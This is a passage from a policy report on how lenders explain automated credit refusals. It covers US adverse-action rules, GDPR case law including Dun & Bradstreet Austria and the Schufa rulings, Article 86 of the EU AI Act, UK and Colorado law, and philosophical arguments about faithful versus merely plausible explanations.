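The commentary doesn't prescribe a method for choosing the principal reasons. For scoring systems, it accepts comparing the applicant either with applicants who only just passed or with all applicants, the two comparisons that Barocas and colleagues described.

The main reason for Ana's result can depend on whom she is compared with. Compared with people who only just passed, it was her income. Compared with all applicants, it could be something else if most of them had lived at their addresses for years and more of them had low incomes or missed payments.

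| Factor | Ana | Just passed: average | Ana's shortfall | All applicants: average | Ana's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Address | −30 | −25 | 5 | −5 | 25 |
| Income | −20 | 0 | 20 | −15 | 5 |
| Missed payment | −5 | 0 | 5 | −10 | None |
| Job | +25 | +25 | None | +20 | None |

When she is compared with all applicants, her address becomes the main reason, and the missed payment drops off the list because she did better on it than the average applicant. Both lists are accurate, and the commentary permits both.

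The two methods would lead her to take different steps. If she fixed only her income, she would still be refused, but if she waited until the address penalty disappeared, she would get the loan. In this example the comparison with all applicants gives the more useful advice, but with other averages the other method could, because neither is designed to find what would have changed the decision. A lender could use a method that is, but only if its results were substantially similar to those of one of the two methods in the commentary.

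Giving several reasons reduces the problem, because a letter that listed all of Ana's shortfalls would mention both her income and her address, whichever comparison the lender used. But she still wouldn't know which to work on first.

Both methods also assume that each factor has its own points. A complex model doesn't assign points this way, so the lender first has to use a tool like SHAP to divide the result among the factors. For a simple points table, SHAP would match the subtraction above except for the sign. For a complex model, different tools can give different main reasons, and the commentary gives no guidance on choosing between them.

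Researchers can't easily audit these letters the way they audited Facebook and TikTok, because they would have to apply for loans as invented people, and lying to a bank on a loan application is a federal crime. A regulator that can examine the lender's model could audit the letters much more easily. According to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026), banks in Colorado must show customers all the data that an AI system used to deny them a loan, starting in January 2027. Ana could then spot a wrong address, but she couldn't see how many points she had lost because of it.

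### The withdrawn guidance on complex models

The CFPB issued two circulars telling enforcement agencies how it thought the law applied to complex models. In 2022, it concluded that a lender can't use a model so complex that the lender can't give specific and accurate reasons for refusing credit. In 2023, it addressed the regulation's sample forms, which include a checklist of common reasons such as too few credit references. It said a lender can't just tick the nearest item if the real reason isn't on the list. If a lender's model rejected an applicant because of where she shopped, for example, the lender would have to tell her that.

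Neither circular is in effect. As of June 2026, the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* still listed both among the 67 documents that the agency withdrew on 12 May 2025. According to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025), the CFPB decided that nobody should enforce the documents while it reviewed its guidance, and noted that the withdrawal was not necessarily final. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) points out that the CFPB didn't dispute the content or conclusions of any of the documents. NCLC's 2025 guide for consumer lawyers explains how they can still use the withdrawn interpretations in court.

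The underlying duty still applies. In August 2026 the commentary was still on the CFPB's website, including its requirements that reasons be accurate and that lenders disclose a factor even if its relevance is unclear. Those requirements have no exception for complex models or for reasons missing from a sample form. So in December 2026 a lender that invents a reason, or picks a convenient one from the checklist, is still breaking the rules. But lenders no longer have a plain warning from the agency that complexity is no excuse, and some may take its absence as a sign that the agency is less interested in enforcing the requirements for complex models.

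Regulation B changed in July 2026. Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists three principal changes, none of which concerns refusal letters. But one of them, the removal of provisions that supported disparate-impact claims, could affect what an applicant can do with an accurate letter. In these claims, people challenge a policy because it disadvantages a group, whether or not the lender intended that. Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups sued over the changes in October.

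If the changes stand, a lender could truthfully give applicants a reason for refusal that is a proxy for race, and the regulation would give them less support for challenging its use. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports a November warning from the Federal Reserve that rent and employment records can serve as proxies for race. "Length of employment", an ordinary reason on refusal letters, comes from employment records.

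## What the law on automated decisions requires of an explanation

US lenders must give accurate reasons for refusing credit, but those reasons can be very incomplete. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers many kinds of automated decisions, including those about loans and jobs. It requires companies to give people meaningful, understandable information about these decisions.

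### Accuracy and plain language in the GDPR

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the example of an online credit application that is refused automatically. A company can still decide this way if it needs to for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or on consent, it must let the person get a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision.

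Article 15(1)(h) lets a person subject to an automated decision ask the company for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the decision's expected consequences. Under Article 12, the company has to answer concisely and in plain language. These duties can conflict, because a full account of a complex model isn't concise. Only the preamble mentions a right to an explanation of an individual decision, so lawyers disagreed about whether people had one.

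A company other than the one that refused the applicant may have to provide the information. In December 2023, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled on scores from Schufa, Germany's dominant credit bureau. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another company relies heavily on the score to decide whether to offer someone a contract.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

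The leading case on what the information must contain is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a woman, identified only as CK, a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment from Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it didn't have to tell CK more than it already had. It had given her a score and said that certain socio-demographic data about her received "equal weighting". In October 2019, the Federal Administrative Court found that this didn't let her understand how the company had arrived at its prediction. The City of Vienna was supposed to enforce the judgment but declined, saying that the company had done its duty, although it had told CK nothing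 more.

CK then sued in Vienna's Administrative Court, which saw clear signs that the explanation was probably false as well as vague. According to the information she had received, her credit standing was very good, but the assessment behind the refusal had treated her as unable to pay even €10 a month. The "equal weighting" explanation was simple and sounded fair, but it apparently described a different calculation from the one that led to her being refused the contract.

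The Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what the company should disclose. The expert said it should disclose at least the data about CK, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert added that, to let CK check this information, the company should also list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The court then asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR requires this much disclosure.

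### Why a formula and a vague summary both fail

The Court of Justice compared the word "meaningful" in different language versions of the GDPR. Some stress that the information should be useful or relevant, others that it should be important, and the Court treated these meanings as complementary. It also reasoned that the information is meant to help people contest decisions, which they can't do effectively without understanding the reasons for them. The Court therefore concluded that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation".

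The company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The words "actually applied" require the explanation to be faithful. This would rule out the explanation with 98% fidelity that attributed refusals to short credit histories when they were based on where people lived.

A company can't satisfy the law by giving a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise or intelligible. Nor can it refuse to explain a decision because its system is complex. A vague summary isn't enough either, because the person must be able to understand which of her data the company used and, according to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), how it used them. Dun & Bradstreet therefore had to explain why its real assessment of CK differed from the "equal weighting" result it had sent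 her.

The Court suggested that one way to meet both demands is to tell the person how much the result would have changed if her data had been different. Removing the address penalty would have got Ana the loan, but removing either the income penalty or the missed-payment penalty alone would not. If the lender had to tell her this, it could no longer pass off the missed payment as the reason.

However, the Court left the Vienna court to decide whether such an explanation would be enough, and didn't say how many changes the explanation must cover. If one change is enough, the fictional lender that refused Alice could choose to tell her that owning property would have got her the loan, and hide its bias by omitting that being a man would have too. The lender would have to mention her sex if the explanation had to cover every item of data the system used.

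Suppose Ana's lender is in the EU and no human took part in the refusal. The ruling would probably apply to her four possible explanations as follows:

| What the lender tells Ana | Does she learn which data it used? | Does she learn how they led to the refusal? | Would it be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full list, with points | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Mainly your short time at this address" | One item of four | Partly | Uncertain |
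| "You missed a payment" | One item of four | No | No |
| "You did not meet our criteria" | No | No | No |

The full list is in effect the lender's formula, but it passes because the Court objected only to complex formulas, and anyone can add up four numbers and compare the total with a pass mark. The sentence about her address is harder to judge. It is faithful and shows her what would have changed the result, but it leaves out that the lender also used her income, job and payments.

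### What the person can check, and trade secrets

CK had a right to check that the data about her were correct and that Dun & Bradstreet had processed them lawfully. If the company had withheld the credit profile it made for the phone operator, she could demand the profile too.

The Vienna court had asked whether CK must receive enough information to tell if the explanation itself was true. It warned that the right would otherwise be useless, because any company could supply incorrect information. The Court of Justice replied that the company has to explain what it really did. It did not adopt the expert's list as a minimum, or hold that CK must be able to test the explanation against the model herself. A company that lies in its explanation therefore breaks the law, but the person who receives it may be unable to find out.

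A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied people access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, but the Court held that a country can't decide the outcome of that weighing in advance.

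The procedure starts only when a company claims that it has something to protect. If Ana's lender writes "You missed a payment" and mentions no secret, it has no reason to show its scoring table to anyone unless she complains.

### How later cases applied the ruling

A court in Wiesbaden gave the fullest account of what a proper explanation should contain. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* describes the case of a woman who applied for a €5,000 loan in 2018. The bank classed her Schufa score of 85.96% as "significantly increased to high risk" and refused the loan, although Schufa had no record of missed payments. Schufa sent her a list of the types of data it generally used, and in 2020 Hesse's data protection commissioner decided this was enough.

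In late 2025, the court disagreed and ordered the commissioner to act against Schufa. According to IHK Saarland, a chamber of commerce, the court found that abstract or general information was not enough. PPC Land reports that Schufa must tell the woman which data it used, why those data help predict repayment, and whether her neighbourhood affected the result. It must also rank the factors by influence and explain how changes in them would alter her score, but it can keep its formulas and comparison groups secret.

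A ranking would show that the answer Ana received was misleading, because the missed payment would come last. The question about neighbourhoods would also have revealed that the lender was refusing people because of their district.

Austria's data protection authority asked for much the same in a case about an energy contract. Its order, which the privacy group noyb (2025) published, gave a company four weeks to disclose the specific data behind a score and the mathematical and statistical principles it had used. The company also had to explain how important each item was and how it had affected the result.

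Other courts have focused on who can claim an explanation. In June 2026, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026) considered the case of a man whose credit score a mail-order company had looked up in 2019. Such companies use scores to decide whether a customer may pay by invoice or in instalments. The data protection authority had ordered the credit agency to explain the score, and a lower court upheld the order because the score could have affected such a decision. The higher court overturned this ruling because the possibility of harm was not enough, and nobody had established that the company had made a particular decision about him.

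Germany's Federal Court of Justice adopted a similar condition on 21 October 2026 but made it easier to meet. In the four cases before the court, Schufa had answered requests in 2023. According to Schebitz (2026), in *SCHUFA-Auskunft*, it had sent people their scores, their rating levels, the estimated probability that they would pay, and the types of data used, with the default risk for each type. A court in Dresden had ordered Schufa to disclose more.

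The federal court sent the cases back. Nicolas (2026), in *SCHUFA-Urteil*, explains that Schufa owes the fuller explanation only if the score was decisive for a decision with serious consequences, such as a refused contract. Courts will presume that it was decisive if people show that Schufa sent the score and that an unfavourable decision followed soon afterwards, so they don't have to prove how the other company used it. Hesse (2026), in *SCHUFA vor Gericht*, notes that outsiders could seldom prove that a score was decisive any other way. In 2025, a court in Bayreuth had used a related presumption, that a score strongly influenced a company's decision if the company paid for it, unless someone shows otherwise (LG Bayreuth, *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall*, 2025).

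The federal court, Germany's highest for civil cases, also held that the table of scores and data types in Schufa's 2023 replies would not be enough for anyone who does have the right. It left the Dresden court to decide how much more Schufa must say.

In *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("transparency only when it hurts"), a commentary for the news site netzpolitik.org, Hubrig (2026) calls the rulings a dangerous change of course. The condition is no obstacle for Ana, who has already been refused, but it would stop someone from finding an error in their score before applying for a loan.

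Schufa has simplified the score itself, replacing a system that could draw on more than 250 factors with one that uses twelve criteria. The points for each are published, so people can calculate their own scores. This greatly reduces the conflict between accuracy and plain language, because a complete explanation of a simple system can also be short. The Wiesbaden court treated the plan for the new score as evidence against Schufa's claim that it needed to keep so much of the old one secret.

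### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

The GDPR's right to an explanation applies only when a decision is automated or a score largely determines it. Ana might not have that right if a loan officer had seriously considered her application and consulted the score without relying on it heavily. The EU's AI Act, a separate law that regulates AI systems according to their risks, partly fills this gap.

Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person can ask for an explanation if an organisation made a decision about her "on the basis of the output" from certain high-risk AI systems, even if a human made the final decision. The right covers systems listed in Annex III of the act, except those for critical infrastructure. The list includes systems that assess creditworthiness, select job applicants, evaluate students or determine eligibility for public benefits. The decision must have legal or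 similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

Ana makes her request to the "deployer", the organisation that used the system, which here is the lender and not the software's developer. The lender must give her "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role the AI system played in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 doesn't define "clear and meaningful". Unlike the GDPR, it also doesn't mention the logic involved, so it is uncertain whether the lender must explain how the system calculated its output. Article 86 doesn't apply where other EU law already provides the same right.

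"You missed a payment" would not be an adequate explanation if the lender had simply followed the score. It doesn't mention the AI system, and the missed payment accounted for only 5 of the 55 penalty points, so it was hardly a main element of the decision. The case is less clear if an officer saw the low score, looked through Ana's file and refused her because of the missed payment. The explanation would then be faithful to the officer's reason but not to the system's. The lender would still have to explain what part the score had played, but it might be able to say only that the system had recommended refusal, without mentioning that the recommendation depended on her address.

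Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 86*). On 27 July 2026, an amending regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). It postponed sections 1 to 3 of the act's Chapter III, which contain the main rules on high-risk systems (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). For systems in Annex III, those sections now apply from 2 December 2027.

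In the version of the amended act on the Service Desk, an official EU site, Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the postponement doesn't cover it. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that provisions the EU had not postponed began to apply on 2 August 2026. People have therefore probably been able to use Article 86 since then.

A lender could still argue that nobody has an Article 86 right before December 2027. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which classifies Annex III systems as high-risk, is in the postponed part of Chapter III, so no system would legally be high-risk until then. Also, under a transitional rule reproduced in *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the act covers high-risk systems that were already in use before Chapter III's start date only if they change significantly afterwards. A lender that keeps its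 old system unchanged might therefore never owe Ana an explanation under Article 86.

### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22, which covers automated decisions, with Articles 22A to 22D. These generally allow organisations to make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement, with tighter limits when the decision uses sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. The organisation must give people information about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask.

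People in the UK can still request meaningful information about the logic involved in an automated decision. British courts may take the Dun & Bradstreet ruling into account but don't have to follow it. On its own, the duty to give "information about" a decision is loose enough that a lender might try to meet it with "You missed a payment".

The regulator's guidance is more demanding. *Explaining decisions made with AI*, published in 2020 by the Information Commissioner's Office and the Alan Turing Institute, advises organisations to give truthful, meaningful explanations and to suit them to the audience. A lender could therefore write one version for Ana and a more technical one for an auditor, as long as both were true.

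The sentence about Ana's missed payment is true, so a rule against false statements wouldn't forbid it. But the guidance also describes a "rationale explanation", which gives the reasons that led to a decision, and the missed payment didn't decide her application. A lender that sent only that sentence would be disregarding the guidance, though not necessarily breaking the law, because the guidance isn't binding in itself.

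### Colorado

Colorado's AI law concerns "consequential decisions", those that significantly affect people's access to things like credit, jobs, education and housing. As passed in 2024, it would have required an organisation to give the principal reasons for an unfavourable decision and say how an AI system had contributed to it. The organisation would also have had to let people correct wrong data and appeal the decision.

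The state has since amended the law. From January 2027, as Crosman reported, banks will have to show customers all the data an AI system used to deny them a loan. Ana would then see that the lender had considered her address, income, job and payments. If her letter mentioned only the missed payment, she would at least know the other three played some part.

But a complete list of data could still leave her believing that the missed payment was what mattered. The federal credit rules would help her more, because they require lenders to give their principal reasons.

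### Who could discover that the reason was misleading

Dun & Bradstreet had told CK that her credit was very good, which conflicted with a refusal on grounds of poor credit. Ana's missed payment is a plausible reason to refuse a loan, so nothing in her letter would prompt her to complain.

If she became suspicious, the GDPR would give her the best way to investigate. She could ask for her data and the score, then ask whether she would have got the loan without the missed payment. That question is hard to evade, because the true answer is no and a false one would clearly break the law. In Colorado, she might think of the same question after seeing the list of data. Under Article 86, she could ask about the main elements of the decision, but the lender might be freer to answer in general terms.

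To confirm the answer, someone would have to run the lender's system with the missed payment removed. A data protection authority in the EU can demand all the information it needs from a company, and a court can examine the system with the help of an expert like the one in Vienna. But an authority may not use these powers. The Hessian commissioner accepted Schufa's standard list until a court intervened, and the City of Vienna accepted Dun & Bradstreet's account even after a court had found it inadequate.

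The process is also slow. The woman in Wiesbaden asked Schufa about her score in August 2018 and waited more than seven years for the judgment. CK won her first case in October 2019, and it took until February 2025 for the Court of Justice to explain what that entitled her to know.

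## When simplifying is honest, and what norms could require

A lender can obey a rule against false statements and still mislead Ana by choosing which true reason to give her. Requiring the lender to tell her everything would be a poor remedy, since useful explanations nearly always leave something out. The harder problem is deciding which omissions are harmless.

### Why people and scientists leave things out

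Miller's survey of social science, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, describes everyday explanations as selective and contrastive. People pick one or two causes out of many, and they explain why one thing happened rather than another. In Jacovi and Goldberg's example, a man's thirst explains why he drank water instead of nothing, but not why he chose water over tea. A lender that gives a single reason is therefore doing what people normally do, but the reason needs to answer the applicant's question.

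Scientists go further and include things they know to be false. The ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature, assumes that gas particles don't interact, although they do. Philosophers call such deliberate distortions idealizations. Catherine Elgin, who calls them "felicitous falsehoods", argues that they are a lasting part of how scientists understand the world, not just faults they have yet to fix.

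*Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher 2022) uses this idea to defend surrogate models. Critics object that a surrogate calculates its answers differently from the system it explains and sometimes gives different answers, so it can offer only rationalizations. Fleisher replies that scientists learn a great deal from idealized models that also misrepresent what they describe, so perfect fidelity can't be necessary for understanding.

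This reply defeats an objection to surrogates in general, but it doesn't show that any particular surrogate is good. Some philosophers also think that all the understanding we get from a scientific model comes from its true parts, and that the false parts are merely convenient. Whether or not they are right, Ana would need some assurance that whatever the lender left out or distorted didn't matter.

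### Sullivan's test

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, proposes a way to check this. She compares the gas law with a 2021 Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computing time, the model treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms could travel much further, so it attributed too much of the pollution to farms. Both the law and the model contain falsehoods, so falsehood alone can't be what was wrong with the model.

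Sullivan borrows a standard from the philosopher Michael Strevens, who holds that a good idealization keeps the factors that made a difference to the outcome and distorts only those that didn't. For example, the ideal gas law ignores interactions between particles, which hardly affect how a gas behaves at low pressure and high temperature. Physicists can confirm this with a more exact equation, whose interaction terms nearly vanish under those conditions. At high pressure the interactions matter, so physicists use other laws.

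The same kind of check works for Ana's points. She has −30 for her address, −20 for income, −5 for the missed payment and +25 for her job, and she needs 0. Of the seven ways to remove one or more of her three penalties, four would get her the loan, and all four include removing the address penalty. The lender can therefore leave her income and the missed payment out of the explanation and still tell her what decided the result.

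By this standard, it could even lie about them. Suppose it wrote, "We considered only your address and your job." Those two factors total −5, so she would still be refused, and removing the address penalty would still get her approved. Setting the other two penalties to zero is like assuming that particles don't interact.

| What the lender tells Ana | Is it true? | Does it explain the refusal? | Is it safe as advice? |
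|---|---|---|---|
| "Mainly your short time at this address" | Yes | Yes | Only if nothing else gets worse |
| "We considered only your address and your job" | No | Yes | No |
| "You missed a payment" | Yes | No | No |

The last column matters because Sullivan holds that an idealization has to suit its purpose, such as understanding, recourse or contestation. Ana would have no points to spare without the address penalty, but according to the false sentence she would have 25.

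The lender that refused everyone in one district and blamed their short credit histories also fails the test. Its explanation had 98% fidelity but distorted the only factor that made a difference. As with the Dutch model, the explanation shifted the blame, here from the lender's treatment of a district to the applicants' finances.

Sullivan concludes that the leading methods for scoring factors often fail as idealizations, as do counterfactuals. Fleisher is more optimistic and argues that LIME does pick out the factors that make a difference. This disagreement is hard to settle for a complex model, because someone has to know what made a difference before they can check whether an explanation distorts it.

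### The trouble with aiming to persuade

Jacovi and Goldberg object to pursuing plausibility at all. People explain things to teach, check someone's reasoning, assign blame or persuade, among other reasons. Persuasion is the explainer's goal, whereas Ana wants to know how the lender decided and gains nothing from feeling convinced that the decision was right. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore treat the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical issue, not just a technical choice.

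They give an imaginary example in which nobody intends to deceive. A system classifies a film review as negative because it mentions Iran, a word associated with negative reviews in its training data. The reviewer also wrote that the film was disappointingly short. People would avoid giving "Iran" as a reason, so a system trained to copy human reasons learns to highlight the reviewer's disappointment instead. The highlight looks like an innocent mistake and hides the objectionable reason.

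The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes another danger in *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021). Nobody has time to investigate everything, so people treat the feeling that something is clear as a sign that they can stop. Anyone who can produce that feeling without giving them understanding can end their inquiry early. Being told "You missed a payment" could keep Ana from asking further questions, and a satisfaction survey wouldn't record that harm.

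Decision makers can also deliberately pick whichever counterfactuals serve their own interests. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) discusses this practice, which Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call "explanation hacking". A company might do it to hide a fault, or to steer people's financial or educational choices through its recommendations.

A ban on deliberate deception would not be enough. *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021) distinguishes "dark patterns", which designers create to trick people, from explanations that do harm despite the designers' good intentions. The second group includes the cases of the imaginary film classifier and the developer in Herman's warning who keeps whichever explanation the public likes best. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) adds that the features that make good explanations persuasive can also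 convince people to trust a system that doesn't deserve it.

### Uses for which plausibility is enough

Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, reply that some readers don't need a faithful explanation. Suppose a student asks a language model for the value of 5!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 5. The model may have memorised the answer, but telling her that would teach her nothing. It is better to show her that 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120, even if the model didn't work it out that way.

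Agarwal and colleagues contrast this with a model that predicts a patient's risk of epilepsy. Its explanation lists medically sensible factors, such as white blood cell count, but the prediction depends on something like the number of days since the last appointment. A doctor reassured by the explanation may accept a bad prediction. They conclude that the right balance depends on the use, and that health, finance and law need faithful explanations.

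The student's case supports plausibility less than it seems to. The multiplication is correct and she can check it, whereas a convincing but wrong method would harm her. She also asked about factorials, not the model, so explaining factorials answers her question. Ana asked about the lender's decision, so she needs an explanation of that decision.

Faithfulness isn't enough either. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) points out that faithful explanations can seem opaque or arbitrary to users, because details of a model's internal workings may have no clear connection to their goals. If Ana's lender used 100 decision trees, a printout of all of them would be faithful but would help her very little.

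The 2026 position paper by Herrewijnen and colleagues puts actionability first, meaning that an explanation should help people make better decisions and act on them. They still require faithfulness because, they write, nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. A useful but unfaithful letter would therefore not meet their standard.

They are less strict about explanations for people who make the decision themselves. A doctor can compare a language model's arguments for and against a diagnosis with the patient's test results, so it matters less how the model produced those arguments. Ana, however, has no separate evidence about the lender's system to compare with her letter.

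### Acceptance that a decision deserves

Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that a decision was made rightly and should be accepted, while actual legitimacy is whether that belief is correct. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, uses "legitimacy" to mean the belief, as sociologists often do, and argues that regulators should pursue it as well as safety. An AI system could make excellent decisions and still provoke a crisis if the public didn't accept its authority.

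The belief can also be mistaken. Abiri cites a study by Fu, Xu and Zhang in which orderly legal procedures, without any guarantee of rights, made people in China see policies as more legitimate. This held even for online censorship, though signs of fair treatment, such as being heard and respected, had a larger effect. Abiri warns of "legitimacy-washing", in which companies could publish rules that don't constrain them or hold consultations that change nothing.

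Karl de Fine Licht and Jenny de Fine Licht argued in 2020 for giving the public less than full transparency. Public bodies need people to accept their decisions, because coercion is costly and morally problematic. The de Fine Lichts argue that justifying decisions can be enough to win this acceptance, without the harm that full transparency might do. Kizilcec's experiment with disappointed students weakly supports their argument.

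Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, defend justification on moral grounds. They distinguish a motivating reason, which moved someone to act, from a normative reason, which makes the action right. In their view, surrogate models are meant to reveal motivating reasons but at most provide normative ones. People trusted paracetamol for decades without anyone fully knowing how it relieves pain. But nobody should trust an organ-allocation system that disadvantages patients with red sports cars, even if it does so openly. They conclude that a reliable and justifiable model can deserve trust even if nobody can explain it.

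The objection is that a justification can lead people to accept a decision that doesn't merit acceptance, as in legitimacy-laundering. The de Fine Lichts' argument is about what makes people accept decisions, so it could be correct without answering this objection.

The comparison with paracetamol also depends on independent testing. Researchers tested the drug that patients take, and regulators checked the results. The equivalent for Ana would be someone testing the lender's actual model, rather than judging whether the reason in her letter sounds sensible.

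One way to judge whether Ana's acceptance is deserved is to ask whether she would still accept the decision after seeing the full list of points. If she would, the short letter only saved her time. If she would object to losing 30 points for moving, she accepted the decision only because she hadn't seen the list. This test is inferred from the objection, and passing it doesn't prove that a decision was legitimate, because people sometimes accept unjust rules that they fully understand.

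Huang and Grote point out that justification is also limited because it concerns the use of a model on everyone. Developers and companies have to show that the model is reliable and appropriate. Even if they do, it may have treated one applicant wrongly, and a general justification gives that person nothing they can use to challenge the decision.

### Changing the next decision or overturning this one

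Recourse and contestation require different information. Huang and Grote describe recourse as forward-looking and cooperative, because an applicant who wants it accepts the decision and asks how to get a better one next time. Contestation concerns a past decision that the applicant thinks was wrong, and it puts her in conflict with the company that made it.

They argue that a single counterfactual can't both advise people and give them grounds for a complaint. Good advice mentions things people can change, such as savings or experience, while grounds for a complaint are often things they can't easily change, such as race, sex or age. In their example, Kenji would have got a job with one more year of experience, and he would also have got it if he were white. He can use the first fact to decide what to do next, and the second as grounds to demand that the employer reconsider.

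Sullivan and Kasirzadeh's remedy for explanation hacking is to give people the explanation that best helps them understand why the decision was made. Huang and Grote think people need more than this to contest a decision. Race might not be the main reason Kenji was rejected, so an honest explanation of the main reason could leave it out. They argue he should still be able to contest the decision, because changing only his race would have changed the result.

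Advice can also do harm by making a refusal seem to be the applicant's responsibility. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, argue that explanations can give people a false sense of control over a system, which could let developers blame the people it harms. The applicants who spent two years building up their credit histories before the lender refused them because of their district would be easy to blame in this way.

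Finding the right counterfactual can take many attempts. Huang and Grote describe a case in which being white wouldn't have got someone an interview and nor would being a man, but being a white man would. Someone looking for discrimination therefore has to check combinations. With n traits that each have one alternative value, that means

2ⁿ − 1 counterfactuals

or seven for three traits and 1,023 for ten.

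In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) show that a suspicious-looking explanation may not be enough to overturn a decision. The bank in John-Mathews's experiment would have approved a larger loan than the one it refused. A larger loan is normally riskier, so the model seems to have made a mistake, but the mistake could be the hypothetical approval, in which case the bank was right to refuse the smaller loan. Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar results for counterfactuals, LIME and a third method. When such an explanation conflicts with a sound intuition, it shows that the model is wrong somewhere near the applicant's case, but not necessarily about the applicant.

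They identify three kinds of evidence that should persuade a lender to reverse a decision by its own standards. The simplest is evidence that the lender used incorrect data. Huang and Grote give the example of Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because its records overstate her debts relative to her income. A counterfactual would reveal the mistake only if it mentioned that ratio, so it would be easier to show her the data and ask whether they are correct.

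Another kind is relevant evidence that the system never considered. For example, a student accused of cheating could produce early drafts of the essay. Ana might show that she lived at her previous address for ten years and moved only because her landlord sold the building.

The remaining kind is disagreement among equally good models. Developers make arbitrary choices during training, so the same process could have produced many models that perform about equally well overall but disagree about particular people. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, if the applicant's data are correct,

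chance of a wrong decision ≥ the smaller of the share of models that approve and the share that refuse

Suppose 65 of 100 such models would refuse Ana and 35 would approve her. Whichever decision is correct, at least 35 of the models are wrong, so a lender that picked one at random would have at least a 35% chance of getting her case wrong.

The 35% figure needs careful wording in a letter. It describes how often the lender's way of choosing a model would go wrong for someone with Ana's data. It doesn't mean there is a 35% chance that her refusal was wrong, because that chance depends on which answer is correct. Still, she could learn from it that the decision was far from clear-cut.

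Freiesleben and colleagues hold lenders to the lenders' own standards, so these kinds of evidence wouldn't help Ana argue that penalising people for moving is unfair. She would first have to learn that the lender does this, and then make a legal or moral argument against it.

### Truth, and the factors that decided the result

Several norms could narrow the gap between what persuades people and what informs them. The simplest is to say nothing false. US credit rules and British guidance already require this in different ways, but companies don't always manage it, as the case of the TikTok account that had never commented shows.

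Lenders would have to give up harmless idealizations, which Sullivan's test would allow, but for refusal letters that seems a small loss. Physicists know that the gas law is an idealization, and passengers know that London Underground tunnels aren't as straight as the lines on the map, but Ana can't know which parts of her letter are idealized. The lender can also replace "We considered only your address and your job" with a true sentence of about the same length, such as "Your income and missed payment did not decide the result."

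A ban on falsehood would still allow "You missed a payment", so a second norm could require a simplified explanation to keep any factor that, if different, would have changed the outcome. This rule for refusal letters is an inference from Sullivan's test and from Huang and Grote's argument about Kenji. It would require Ana's lender to mention her address, and the lender that refused Alice to tell her that it would have approved a man.

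The rule also needs to cover people with more than one serious problem. Suppose Ben has −30 for his address, −30 for his income and +25 for his job, a total of −35. Removing either penalty alone would leave him at −5, and he would still be refused, so a lender could claim that it had nothing to tell him. The rule should therefore include the smallest combinations of factors that would have changed the result, in Ben's case address and income together.

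The main difficulty is searching for combinations. A model with 20 factors has over a million of them, and several may tie for the smallest. A lender could limit the search to combinations of two or three factors, but it should search more thoroughly for those involving traits such as race and sex, because leaving those traits out does the most harm. Someone also has to decide which changes are worth reporting, since telling applicants that they would pass with a large enough income is true of almost anyone and tells them little.

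### One record behind every version

Companies often need different explanations for customers, staff and regulators. A third norm is to draw all of them from one full record. Abiri recommends short public summaries that link to more detailed material, but the proposal covers the rules a system follows, not individual decisions. Herrewijnen and colleagues want a verification step whenever a language model turns technical explanations into prose. Combining the two proposals into a rule about individual refusals is this report's inference.

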